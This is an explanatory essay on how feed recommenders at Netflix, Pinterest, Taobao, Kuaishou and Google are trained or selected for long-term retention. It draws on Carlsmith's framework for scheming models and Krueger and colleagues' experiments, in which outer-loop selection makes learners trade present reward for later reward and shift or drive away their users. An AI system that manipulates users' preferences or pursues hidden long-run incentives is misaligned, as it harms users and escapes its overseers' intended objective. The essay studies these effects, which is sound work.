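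Li and colleagues compared GenRec with Netflix's existing ranker on about 10% of traffic for four weeks. GenRec raised their core online metric by 0.006%, a tiny but statistically significant gain given the size of Netflix's audience, and also improved other short-term and long-term metrics. The test doesn't show how much the reward weights contributed, because the two rankers also differed in architecture, inputs and amount of training data. The old ranker may also have used similar rewards, since the reward models came from a framework Netflix already had. A fair test of the weights would compare GenRec with an otherwise identical version that weighted every example equally.

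The team chose a weighted loss over full reinforcement learning because it was simpler, cheaper to train and more stable. In preliminary experiments, methods such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning similar to the one in Kuaishou's OneRec, had done better than ordinary fine-tuning. Switching to GRPO would not by itself have made the ranker optimise for later visits, because the reward would still have had to account for them.

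### Where the forecasts come from

The quality of such a system depends on knowing which behaviour today predicts a later visit. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users became that active. Given one user who did and one who didn't, the team's model scored the first higher 65–70% of the time. That is good enough for choosing signals to test, but poor for predicting what any one person will do.

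When the engineers measured clicks per post seen and compared them with the user's own recent habits, more clicking went with a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Clicks had looked like a good sign at first mainly because people who see more posts also click more. Saving posts and moving from one post to a chain of related ones remained good signs. The team therefore rewarded the ranker for posts that led to more saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. In a live test, the version that counted downloads and screenshots raised the number of weekly active users by 0.1%. The labels for this reward cover only what happens within the session, so its connection to later visits comes entirely from the engineers' earlier study of who returned.

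*A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the Chinese shopping app Taobao added a forecast of how long a user will watch videos by the same creator over seven days. They wait until the seven days have passed before using an example to train this part of the model, while the other parts learn from the previous day's data. The ranker adds the forecast to its estimates of immediate watching. In a live test, this reduced video views by 0.50% but raised watch time by 0.35% and a three-day measure of return visits by 0.21%. The ranker therefore gave up some engagement in the session if engagement is measured by videos viewed, but not if it is measured by watch time.

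A recommender can also combine early signals with later outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a probabilistic estimate of each item's long-term reward, basing it on early signals at first and correcting it as actual outcomes arrive. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this worked better than relying on short-term signals alone or waiting for the full outcome. The Google study *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* forecast much further ahead, identifying behaviour that predicted more frequent visits five months later and using it as a reward.

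### Whose objective is it?

Suppose SHPI learns from live users and updates its policy as soon as a session ends. The later visits have not happened yet, so they lie outside the incentivised episode by Carlsmith's definition. Training still pushes the policy away from item A, because A lowers the forecast of those visits. Carlsmith notes that with perfect predictions, the updates could be identical to those from real outcomes. They differ wherever the forecast is wrong.

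The definition is harder to apply to some of these systems than to others. When SHPI learns from old logs, its value function is fitted to data that include what users did after each session. Real return visits therefore influence training, but only through averages over many similar users. Taobao's ranker gets its label only after a full week, so what users actually do in that week corrects its forecasts directly. Its incentivised episode arguably lasts seven days, at least for watching the same creator. It would be wrong to call it session-trained, even though it makes each choice within a session.

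The two-part test avoids some of this difficulty because it is based on what the system does. A policy that shows item B passes the first part, since it gives up 0.2 of a sale for a later visit. For the second part, suppose the shop introduces a reminder, like the video app's, that brings every user back three times. Item A is now worth 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 and item B is still worth 1.8, so the policy should switch to A.

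SHPI's policy will switch only after the value function has been re-estimated to reflect the reminder's effect. This step is optional in the live version of the algorithm. If the engineers include it, training can adjust the policy without human intervention, and the long-run objective belongs to the policy and the value function together. If they leave it out, the policy keeps giving up sales for visits that would have happened anyway, until someone corrects it. At Netflix, people do much of this updating. Pan and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers propose a new proxy reward, train a policy on it and run a live test to see whether it improves long-term satisfaction. Netflix's objective is retention, but the ranker optimises whichever proxy the engineers chose most recently.

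The designs differ in whether the trained network contains anything like a long-run goal. SHPI's network estimates how much each item adds to the session's reward and to the value of what follows, and the policy picks the item with the highest estimate. Because this estimate partly reflects future visits and determines the choice, it is closer to an internal goal than anything in LinkedIn's ranker. But it is a single number that combines current sales with future visits, and the network can use it only to choose among the items on offer. Taobao's model produces its seven-day forecast as a separate output, so engineers could remove that objective by setting its weight in the ranking formula to zero. GenRec's design doesn't require its network to represent retention, since the weights have already had their effect during training.

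Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-term profit. The model might learn to pursue the immediate reward or, if the company judges the actions well enough, the profit. It would behave the same way in either case as long as the company's judgement is right. The best evidence of what a recommender is pursuing therefore comes from cases where the forecast of later visits is wrong.

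### When the forecast is wrong

In the two-item example, item B is the better choice if it is followed by more than 2.4 later sessions. Suppose the forecast is three but the true figure is 2.2. Item B is then worth 0.3 + 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.4, which is less than A's 1.5, but the learner still receives a training score of 1.8 for showing it. The policy would lose sales now and gain too few later visits to make up for them, and nothing within the session would reveal the mistake.

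A forecast can fail in this way even if it was accurate when the engineers made it. Keen users may save many posts and return often without the saving causing them to return. A ranker that gets casual users to save more would then raise its reward without changing how often they visit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking deeper activity, longer sessions and faster return is observational, so live tests are needed to show whether changing the behaviour changes the outcome.

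One of their launches shows how this can go wrong. The engineers had found that people who left a post within a second of opening it rarely did anything useful with it and often ended the session. They trained the ranker to predict these brief looks and to rank posts lower if they were likely to cause them. Total activity on the home feed improved. But the team kept measuring and found that retention and engagement among less frequent users were falling, and that some of the home feed's gain had been drawn from other parts of the app.

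The one-second limit suited frequent users, but for the others a look of half a second could be a sign of interest. The engineers lowered the limit to half a second for that group, retuned the weights and ran another month-long test, in which the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. The first version had kept optimising its stand-in for retention while retention fell among some users, and engineers corrected it only after looking at later visits.

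Pan and colleagues report that Netflix models with better offline scores often produced no gain, or even a loss, on live measures of long-term satisfaction. They attribute this mainly to a proxy reward that doesn't fully match satisfaction, so a model can score higher on the proxy while serving members worse. They suggest revising the proxy for the improved model and testing again.

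## Kuaishou's reward for bringing users back sooner

A stand-in for retention can rise while retention falls, as happened in Pinterest's first launch of its penalty for brief looks. Kuaishou has tried to avoid this by including users' actual returns in the reward. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention), which the company has launched fully in its short-video app.

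### A process without breaks between sessions

Whenever a user's app requests more videos, RLUR uses the user's profile, their recent behaviour and the features of the candidate videos to help choose the next six. Requests continue until the user leaves. AI VK's music recommender stops adding up rewards at that point, but RLUR continues into the next session, which it treats as part of the same process with no end.

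The reward that links the sessions is the return time, T, which runs from the last request of one session to the first request of the next. The last request of a session receives T and every earlier request receives 0. Long absences are bad for the company, so training tries to make the total small:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the wait after the current session, T₂ is the wait after the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

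One way of ranking videos might bring a user back after 6 hours this time but after 9 hours every time after that, perhaps because it wears out the user's interest. Another might bring the user back after 8 hours every time. With γ at 0.95, the discounted waits total 177 hours for the first and 160 for the second, so training favours the second, although it makes the next wait two hours longer. With γ below two thirds, training would favour the first.

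### A horizon of twenty sessions

RLUR applies the discount of 0.95 only when a session ends, and the discount between requests in the same session is 1. If every request had a discount of 0.95, then with sessions of twenty requests each, the wait before the user's next session would count for only 38% of its full weight at the start of the current one, and the wait after that for 14%. Under RLUR's rule, the two waits count for 100% and 95%, however many requests each session contains.

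The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the effective horizon is about twenty sessions, and the weight halves after thirteen or fourteen. For someone who opens the app three times a day, the horizon is just under a week, the weight halves in four and a half days, and a wait that begins a month from now has about 1% of full weight. For someone who opens the app once a day, the horizon is nearly three weeks. RLUR's horizon is therefore shorter, in days, for the app's heaviest users.

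RLUR starts updating its policy before all twenty returns have happened. A second network, the critic, estimates the total of all future waits, and RLUR adjusts its policy to lower that estimate. The critic is a value function, fitted in much the same way as SHPI's. Training therefore uses the next return as observed, but relies partly on the critic's forecast for later returns, which new data correct. The incentivised episode, in Carlsmith's sense, clearly extends to the next visit. How much further it extends depends on how quickly training uses each new return.

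### What the reward leaves out

Return times are difficult to learn from. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a user starts to visit more often, nobody can tell which recommendation was responsible. A reward that arrives once a session also gives the learning algorithm little information, and return times depend partly on habit and on events outside the app.

To reduce this noise, Cai and colleagues divide each return time by a predicted return time. To get the prediction, they take a cutoff that 60% of return times fall below and multiply it by the predicted chance that this user will stay away longer than that. With a cutoff of 10 hours and a 40% chance of a longer absence, the predicted return time is 4 hours. A return after 6 hours then scores 1.5, and a return after 2 hours scores 0.5. The score is capped at 3, so a 20-hour absence counts the same as a 12-hour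 one. RLUR therefore learns mainly from whether people come back sooner than expected.

The formula works only if every user eventually comes back. A user who always returned exactly when predicted would score 1 each time, for a discounted total of 20. If the engineers scored a permanent departure as 3 and added nothing afterwards, losing that user would look better than keeping them. If they left out users who never returned, the system would learn nothing from losing them. The paper doesn't explain how Kuaishou handles users who never return.

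Return time is also only half of what RLUR optimises. Because engagement and retention tend to go together, the team added a second critic for watch time and interactions, along with a small bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The policy then minimises

(estimated total return time) − (estimated total engagement)

with a weight of 1 on each. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. The return-time total can never exceed 60, since each score is at most 3 and the discounts add up to 20, whereas a single request for six videos adds 60 to engagement if the user watches each for ten seconds. Unless the team rescaled the two, which the paper doesn't mention, engagement probably dominates.

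### Results in simulation and on the app

Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR in a simulator built from public Kuaishou data. The simulator predicts how users react to videos, when they leave, and on which of the next ten days they return.

| Method | Average return time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM (a search for good ranking weights) | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 (standard reinforcement learning) | 2.009 | 59.2% |
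| RLUR, return-time learning only, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| RLUR, return-time learning only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

With γ at 0, every request still gets full credit for the user's next return, because the discount within a session is 1, so this version is not myopic. It ignores only the returns after that. The drop from 2.001 to 1.961 days therefore measures the benefit of looking beyond the next return, which is about an hour. The other techniques together save a further hour and 40 minutes.

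An hour is also less than the variation between training runs in a later study. Xue, Hu and colleagues (*AURO*, 2023) trained RLUR five times in a similar simulator and reported an average return time of 1.706 days, give or take 0.114 days (about 2.7 hours). Cai and colleagues give no such range for their figures, so the advantage of the longer horizon is plausible but uncertain.

A test on the live app split users at random between RLUR and CEM. After about 100 days, users with RLUR opened the app 0.450% more often than users with CEM. Daily users were 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. For someone who opens the app three times a day, 0.450% means about five extra openings a year. These gains still matter on an app of this size, where the team counts a 0.01% change in retention as statistically significant. Most metrics rose slowly for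 80 days and then sharply for 20, and the paper gives no specific reason for the jump.

RLUR beat the older method in the live test, but the test does not show that the return-time reward was the cause, because RLUR also adapts its weights to each request and learns from engagement. A better comparison would switch off only the return-time term. Xue and colleagues compared RLUR with TD3 on a live platform, with return time as the reward. They found no clear difference in seven-day retention, though users with TD3 spent slightly less time in the app. RLUR's refinements may therefore matter less for retention in practice than they did in the simulator.

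### Eight weights

RLUR influences which videos users see indirectly, by weighting predictions from other models. Those models predict how each candidate video will do on eight measures: watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, shares, comments and visits to the creator's page. RLUR sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each measure, and the app ranks the candidates by the weighted sum.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two videos, as it did with X's posts, but only if each scores higher on at least one measure. If watch time and follows were the only measures, a video that scores 0.5 and 0.05 could never rank above one that scores 0.9 and 0.1, because no permitted weights can make up for lower scores on both. Likewise, RLUR cannot rank a slow documentary above a video with higher predicted scores on all eight measures, even if the documentary would bring someone back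 next week.

A long horizon, the ability to plan and a wide range of actions are therefore separate properties, and the systems described so far combine them differently.

| System | How far ahead training counts | Simulates the future before choosing | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's feed ranker | Reactions to one post | No | Order of posts |
| AI VK's music recommender | About ten tracks, within a session | Yes, up to eight tracks | Choice of track from the catalogue |
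| RLUR | About twenty sessions | No | Eight ranking weights |

RLUR has by far the longest horizon, but it does no planning when it serves a user. Its policy network calculates eight weights from the user's current state in a single step, and the critic is needed only in training.

Engineers can also change one property and leave the others alone. *xMTF* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the fixed formula for combining predictions, which gives the learner more freedom without requiring a longer horizon. *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) lengthens the horizon instead. Its model learns from clicks and return frequency added up over a user's remaining sessions with no discount, though it was tested only on existing datasets. We can infer little from a system's horizon alone about what it could do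 to reach a distant outcome.

### A long-run objective or a tuned controller

RLUR's design seems to meet the two-part test for a long-run objective. Training would favour weights that reduced watch time now if the critic predicted that they would shorten later waits between sessions by enough. The design should also pass the reminder test. If the weights stopped affecting return times, the critic would learn this, and further training would set them for engagement alone, without an engineer having to rewrite the reward.

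A sceptic could accept all of this and still call RLUR a controller that adjusts eight parameters to reduce a measured delay. The critic estimates future returns, so the deployed network need not represent next week's visit at all. On this view, the loss function and the data already explain everything RLUR does, and saying that it has an objective adds as little as saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is.

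But an engineer can't work out from the loss function alone which weights a trained network will choose for a particular user, and knowing the training's purpose helps to predict how those weights will change. If follows stopped bringing people back, RLUR should learn to give them less weight, while X's fixed formula would stay the same. So the word "objective" is useful here, provided it refers to the policy, the critic and the continuing training together. The sceptic is right that the word implies very little else. RLUR has no apparent way to work out a new means of reaching its objective, and it can act only by setting the eight weights.

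The published results also don't show RLUR making the sacrifice that the first part of the test requires. Cai and colleagues do not report what happened to watch time in their live experiment. In the later experiment with AURO, a successor to RLUR, retention, time in the app, clicks, likes and comments all rose together, so the results don't show which the system would prioritise if they conflicted. A shorter return time also wouldn't show that users were better served, since the system might have changed what they wanted.

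### Whether the approach has spread

Kuaishou has continued to train systems on users' observed returns to the app, but this has not become the standard way to build a feed, even there. AURO, which a team mostly from Kuaishou presented in 2025, keeps the return-time reward and adds a component that helps the policy adjust when user behaviour shifts. These shifts can be large. A user's chance of coming back the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. In a two-week live test, AURO raised seven-day retention by 0.0138% over RLUR, with a stated uncertainty of 0.0089%, and the team launched it fully. Other software still ranks and filters AURO's selections before users see them.

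*SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which covers Kuaishou's search engine, gives a list of search results a higher reward if the user searches again sooner than they usually do, and if they search again the next day. The reward is zero if the user has to rephrase the query. A model learns to predict this reward, and the policy uses the prediction to set ranking weights for one query at a time. The policy does not add up rewards from later queries, so its horizon is closer to a day than to RLUR's twenty sessions. In a two-month test on 10% of search traffic, SaFRO's lead in retention over a system trained for engagement kept growing.

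Retention has also become a training target outside the feed. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Kuaishou, describes a system that predicts whether lapsed users will keep coming back if an advertisement draws them in, and uses the prediction to decide how much to bid for the advertising slot. The system is trained on actual visits over the following one and seven days. In a live test, the number of devices that returned rose by 20% among people who still had the app and by 34% among those who had deleted it. Unlike RLUR, this system can spend money to bring someone back.

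Other companies have mostly preferred indirect methods. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest considered reinforcement learning for retention, but judged that it needed too much data and that a reward designed for the home feed might not suit search or notifications. They say another framework, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trains on whether people return to content they saved, which is a narrower kind of observed return. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long Term Optimization*, a Stanford working paper on short videos, trains a model of retention on the most memorable moments of a session.

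Two systems from 2026 on Kuaishou's own video feed use retention to judge the result rather than to train the policy. *SWIM* (2026) learns from what happens within sessions to choose among about 70 possible lists of videos. In a week-long test, it raised time in the app by 0.351% and LT7, the seven-day lifetime measure, by 0.048%. *UniRec* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the software that combines predictions, as RLUR did, but at two stages of ranking. It learns from predicted and observed reactions which of two videos should rank higher, with no reward for return time. After nine weeks it had raised the number of active users by 0.189%, and Kuaishou deployed it fully. The gain is close to RLUR's 0.2%, though the two were measured against different baselines.

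## Long-run selection of short-sighted systems, in experiments and in companies

Kuaishou trained SWIM and UniRec on what users do within sessions, but judged them partly on results over one to nine weeks. Judging whole systems by their results adds an outer loop of optimisation around the inner loop that trains each system. The outer loop can respond to consequences that the training ignores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in simulations that adding an outer loop can make a learner give up immediate reward for more later, even though its own training still counts only immediate reward.

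### Incentives that a learner may not follow

If engineers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. In a feed, inflammatory posts may change the mix of users by attracting people with extreme views and driving moderates away. Individual users' interests may also change if seeing one story makes them more likely to click on similar ones. Such shifts can be harmless or even the purpose of a system. A good collision alarm, for example, changes how people drive so that fewer of the crashes it predicts happen.

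The paper also distinguishes between having an incentive and acting on it. Suppose some users are easier to predict than others. An incentive to drive away the less predictable users is present, because losing them would raise the recommender's score. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would never come to drive them away more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had, and revealed to one that would. A learner pursues the incentive if it does drive them away. It may fail to do so even when the incentive is revealed, perhaps because working out which posts repel which users is too hard.

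Myopic training is a common way to hide such incentives, since it gives no credit for the benefits of having different users later. This is risky because engineers may not realise that myopic training is what keeps their system from changing its users. They could then reveal the incentive by changing another part of the training, even if they leave the reward the same.

### A game against one's past self

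Krueger and colleagues tested which training methods hide an incentive, using tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting (betraying the other), though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects without seeing that move, and its reward depends on both moves.

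| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more now, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so a properly myopic agent should defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails the test.

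Agents trained with REINFORCE, the method behind AI VK's music recommender, almost always passed. As with the agent in Carlsmith's example that could pass points to the next day's agent, each update compares only the moves open now. The reward is a sum of three terms:

reward = (1 if the agent cooperated last time) − 1/2 × (1 if it cooperates now) − 1/2

Only the middle term depends on the current move, and it always favours defecting.

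Carlsmith wonders whether this explanation is complete, because an agent that has just cooperated will get more reward than it expected, and training might then reinforce the policy that led it to cooperate. In this game, the effect cancels out on average. The agent can't see its last move, so under a given policy its current move doesn't depend on it. The bonus from past cooperation therefore reinforces cooperation and defection in proportion to how often the policy already chooses each, which doesn't shift the policy on average.

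A second test showed the same pattern in a learner that only makes predictions. It had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for the current step was zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and reduced the error later. With ordinary training, the learner did not learn to make this trade-off.

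### How selection produced cooperation

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a set number of training steps, called the interval, the outer loop compares the agents' latest rewards, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each agent learns. γ stayed at 0 for every agent, but many now learned to cooperate. Many of the predictors also began to make the guess that lowered their immediate score.

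The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Cooperation was more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent. It was also more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy such an agent.

Agents learned to cooperate even when the interval was a single step and the outer loop saw only one reward. The cooperation therefore cannot be fully explained by the outer loop judging agents over a longer period than their own training does. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues' appendix helps explain why it occurs. Five agents all cooperate and earn 0. They do no learning of their own, so only the outer loop can change them.

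1. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator.
2. The new defector earns 1/2, because the last move in its copy of the game was to cooperate. The original defector earns −1/2, because it is now playing against its own defection.
3. Both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to overwrite defectors with cooperators.
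4. A cooperator that replaces a defector earns −1 on its first move, but the outer loop only overwrites it with another cooperator. It then earns 0 like the rest.

All five are cooperating again within a few more steps. An agent that defects now probably defected last time too, so even a single reward gives some evidence of its past behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. First, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so judging agents over a longer period can be enough by itself to produce cooperation.

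To test the other explanation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. They kept γ at 0 and had the agent choose at random 10% of the time. If the agent had defected on its previous move half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But an agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on its previous move, so its average for cooperating stays near 0. When it happens to defect, it earns 1/2 and may switch to defecting. It then earns −1/2 a step until the average for defecting falls and it goes back to cooperating.

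In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the agent settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, including those five, it ended up mostly cooperating in 10. This also depended on an artificial start, in which the agent had just cooperated and had one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Cooperation therefore emerged unreliably, but once established it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

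If each step counts as a session, the cooperating Q-learner seems to pass the two-part test for a long-run objective. It gives up a reward of 1/2 now for 1 later, and if past cooperation stopped raising its reward, its averages would change and it would eventually go back to defecting. But it doesn't estimate future reward. It has only recorded that cooperating tends to go with higher rewards. The test can therefore identify an outcome that sustains a system's behaviour, but can't show that the system represents that outcome.

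### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulator draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click on, and its prediction determines which type goes at the top. The user clicks on an article. That type of user then becomes more or less loyal depending on how much they like the top article, and their interest in that type of article increases. Every recommender changes its users, so the experiment tests only whether selection makes users change more.

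The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, with and without population-based training, an outer loop that compared the recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate. With selection, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and users' interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

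More accurate recommenders might change their users more simply because they show people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those under selection had changed their users more than the others above about 60% accuracy, but less below it. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could respond to the incentive.

This comparison is less conclusive than the game. Users who have become more alike are easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift, and matching on accuracy does not fully separate the two. The experiment supports the claim that selection can increase a feed's effect on its users, but it does not show any recommender making the deliberate-looking sacrifice that appeared in the game, which here would mean accepting lower accuracy now for higher accuracy later. The simulated users are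 extremely crude, as the paper acknowledges.

The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which learners move to a different copy of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates then raises the reward of the next occupant, its rival for survival in the outer loop, instead of its own. In the simple tests, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though with ten agents and an interval of one step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Q-learning agents defected in every run.

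Swapping failed in the news feed. It made learning harder for recommenders without an outer loop and had no clear effect on how much those with one changed their users. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because each copy of the feed develops its own audience, and a recommender that works well for one audience may work badly for another.

### A company as the outer loop

Engineers at a feed company do by hand much of what population-based training does automatically. In an A/B test, they show each variant of a recommender to a different random group of users, compare the groups on chosen metrics and keep the variant that does best. If the company chooses variants by how often users come back, the feed should get better at bringing them back over many tests, even if every model in it trains only on clicks.

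A platform may run thousands or tens of thousands of these experiments a year, many lasting only days or weeks, according to an estimate in *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. The experiments may lead to dozens or hundreds of changes a year to the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

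Selection can also reward a change in who uses the product, even if no one at the company intended it. Suppose a variant has 100 users, half of whom watch for 5 minutes a day and half for 30 minutes. The average is 17.5 minutes. If the variant drives away 20 of the lighter users, the average among those who remain rises to 20.6 minutes, although total watching falls from 1,750 minutes to 1,650. A company that compares averages among active users will keep the variant, while one that divides by everyone originally assigned to the group will see the loss and reject it. Krueger and colleagues describe this incentive to lose difficult users.

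A company therefore selects for whatever improves the metrics it uses to decide launches. Platforms may track hundreds or thousands of metrics, so Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the ones they use to judge the teams that build recommender systems. Those metrics would give outsiders better evidence of a company's objective than a list of everything it measures. They argue that companies currently reward these teams for short-term gains in usage.

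A variant's description is also a poor guide to how long a period its test covered. *Coarse-to-Fine Long-term Interest Modeling for Generative Recommendation* (Cao, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a long record of each user's behaviour, but the system's live test lasted only two weeks.

### How Google measured slow changes in its users

Google has published one of the clearest accounts of a company selecting for long-run results. Its search advertising team wanted to know whether people who see poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore them, an effect the team calls ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test can't easily detect this, because showing more advertisements changes clicks at once, and even small fluctuations in that immediate effect can hide a slow change in users' habits.

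Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two solutions. The simpler one is to run the test for months and then show both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before. But the team learns nothing about users' habits until the test is over.

The other solution adds a second group that also sees the new version. Google draws this group afresh each day from a large pool of people who normally see the old version. Both groups see the same thing on any given day, but the fixed group has been seeing it for weeks and most people in the fresh group have not. The difference between the groups shows how much the fixed group has learned so far.

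Drawing new users each day works much like context swapping. If Google compared versions only on new users, no version could benefit from the habits it had created, and selection would depend only on immediate effects. Keeping the same people in the same group allows delayed effects to influence the choice. How long users have been exposed to a version therefore matters more than how long they are measured. A single day's clicks can show a long-run effect if users have had three months to develop it, just as a single reward in Krueger and colleagues' game could reflect an agent's earlier behaviour.

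The team found that after each of ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. To see why this matters for selection, suppose extra advertisements raise clicks by 2% immediately but eventually make users 5% less willing to click, and that this decline follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days.

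| Day of the test | Immediate effect | Effect of users' learning | Net effect on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0% | −0.1% | +1.9% |
| 14 | +2.0% | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| 31 | +2.0% | −2.0% | 0.0% |
| 90 | +2.0% | −3.9% | −1.9% |

In this example, a company will keep the extra advertisements if it decides after two weeks but remove them if it waits three months, so a longer test reverses the direction of selection.

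Google did make sacrifices of this kind. It cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. It had also changed its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. Whenever the new formula ran, it could rank ads in a way that lost some immediate clicks, but it could not discover the long-term effect itself, so engineers had to supply that information from their experiments.

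Each long-term study took about three months, so the team had few results from which to build simple models that predict the long-term effect from measurements available in a short test. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the main influences on the long-term effect were the relevance of the advertisements and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google could then judge ordinary short tests by a forecast of their long-term results. This lets a company select for long-term results while running many tests, but how well it selects depends on the accuracy of the forecasts. The models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

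### Tests that last a year or more

Other companies have found effects that a short test would have missed or underestimated. Meta's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describe an experiment that sent some Facebook users only a few notifications. The team kept it running for a year because they suspected that happier users would eventually use the app more. Usage slowly recovered, and after a year people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more. If Meta had ended the test early, it would probably have chosen frequent notifications.

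*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment at the music streaming service Pandora that varied the number of audio advertisements for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of advertisements as a one-month test would have suggested.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a much longer test on Facebook. Since 2013 the company has assigned a random group of new users, 0.5% of the total at the time of the study, to see almost no advertisements for as long as they have an account. In 2022 the researchers, most of whom worked at Meta during the study, offered 53,166 people varying amounts of money to give up Facebook for a month. Some were from this group and the others saw advertisements as usual. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference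 that was not statistically significant. People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook.

Facebook would make different decisions from these results depending on which metric it used. It would remove advertisements to maximise time spent, keep them to maximise revenue, and have little reason to prefer either version if it chose by how much users value the service. A long test doesn't by itself determine a company's long-run objective. Facebook also keeps this group mainly to check that its systems are working as expected, so the group's existence doesn't show that the company selects recommenders over nine years.

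Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms routinely run long tests. Each platform would keep a representative group of users on a frozen version of the product for at least 12 months, compare them with everyone else, and publish the results. The comparison would cover retention, surveys of users' experiences, and measures of harm or benefit. They also want independent audits, partly because a platform could neglect the frozen version, which would make its current product look better by comparison.

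A yearly comparison would come too late to guide most individual launches, and it would show only the combined effect of hundreds of changes. Its main influence would probably be on the metrics a company chooses for its short tests, because a company that expects to publish the yearly result has a reason to choose metrics that predict it.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats retention as only part of what tests should measure. It defines long-term value by people's considered preferences about their own future, and recommends that platforms identify these through settings, surveys and similar evidence. Someone who opens an app every day for a year and regrets it counts as a success if the company selects for retention, but as a failure under this definition. Selecting for retention can therefore give a feed a long-run objective that its users don't share.

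### How strong the selection is

Carlsmith accepts that outer loops can favour long-run objectives. In one of his examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, learning as they go, and the developers keep whichever does best in the final game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. He also mentions researchers who try different learning algorithms and keep the best. But he expects many outer loops to exert much less pressure than gradient descent, the process that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps during training. He considers the pressure from outer loops generally weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely a model is to be a schemer.

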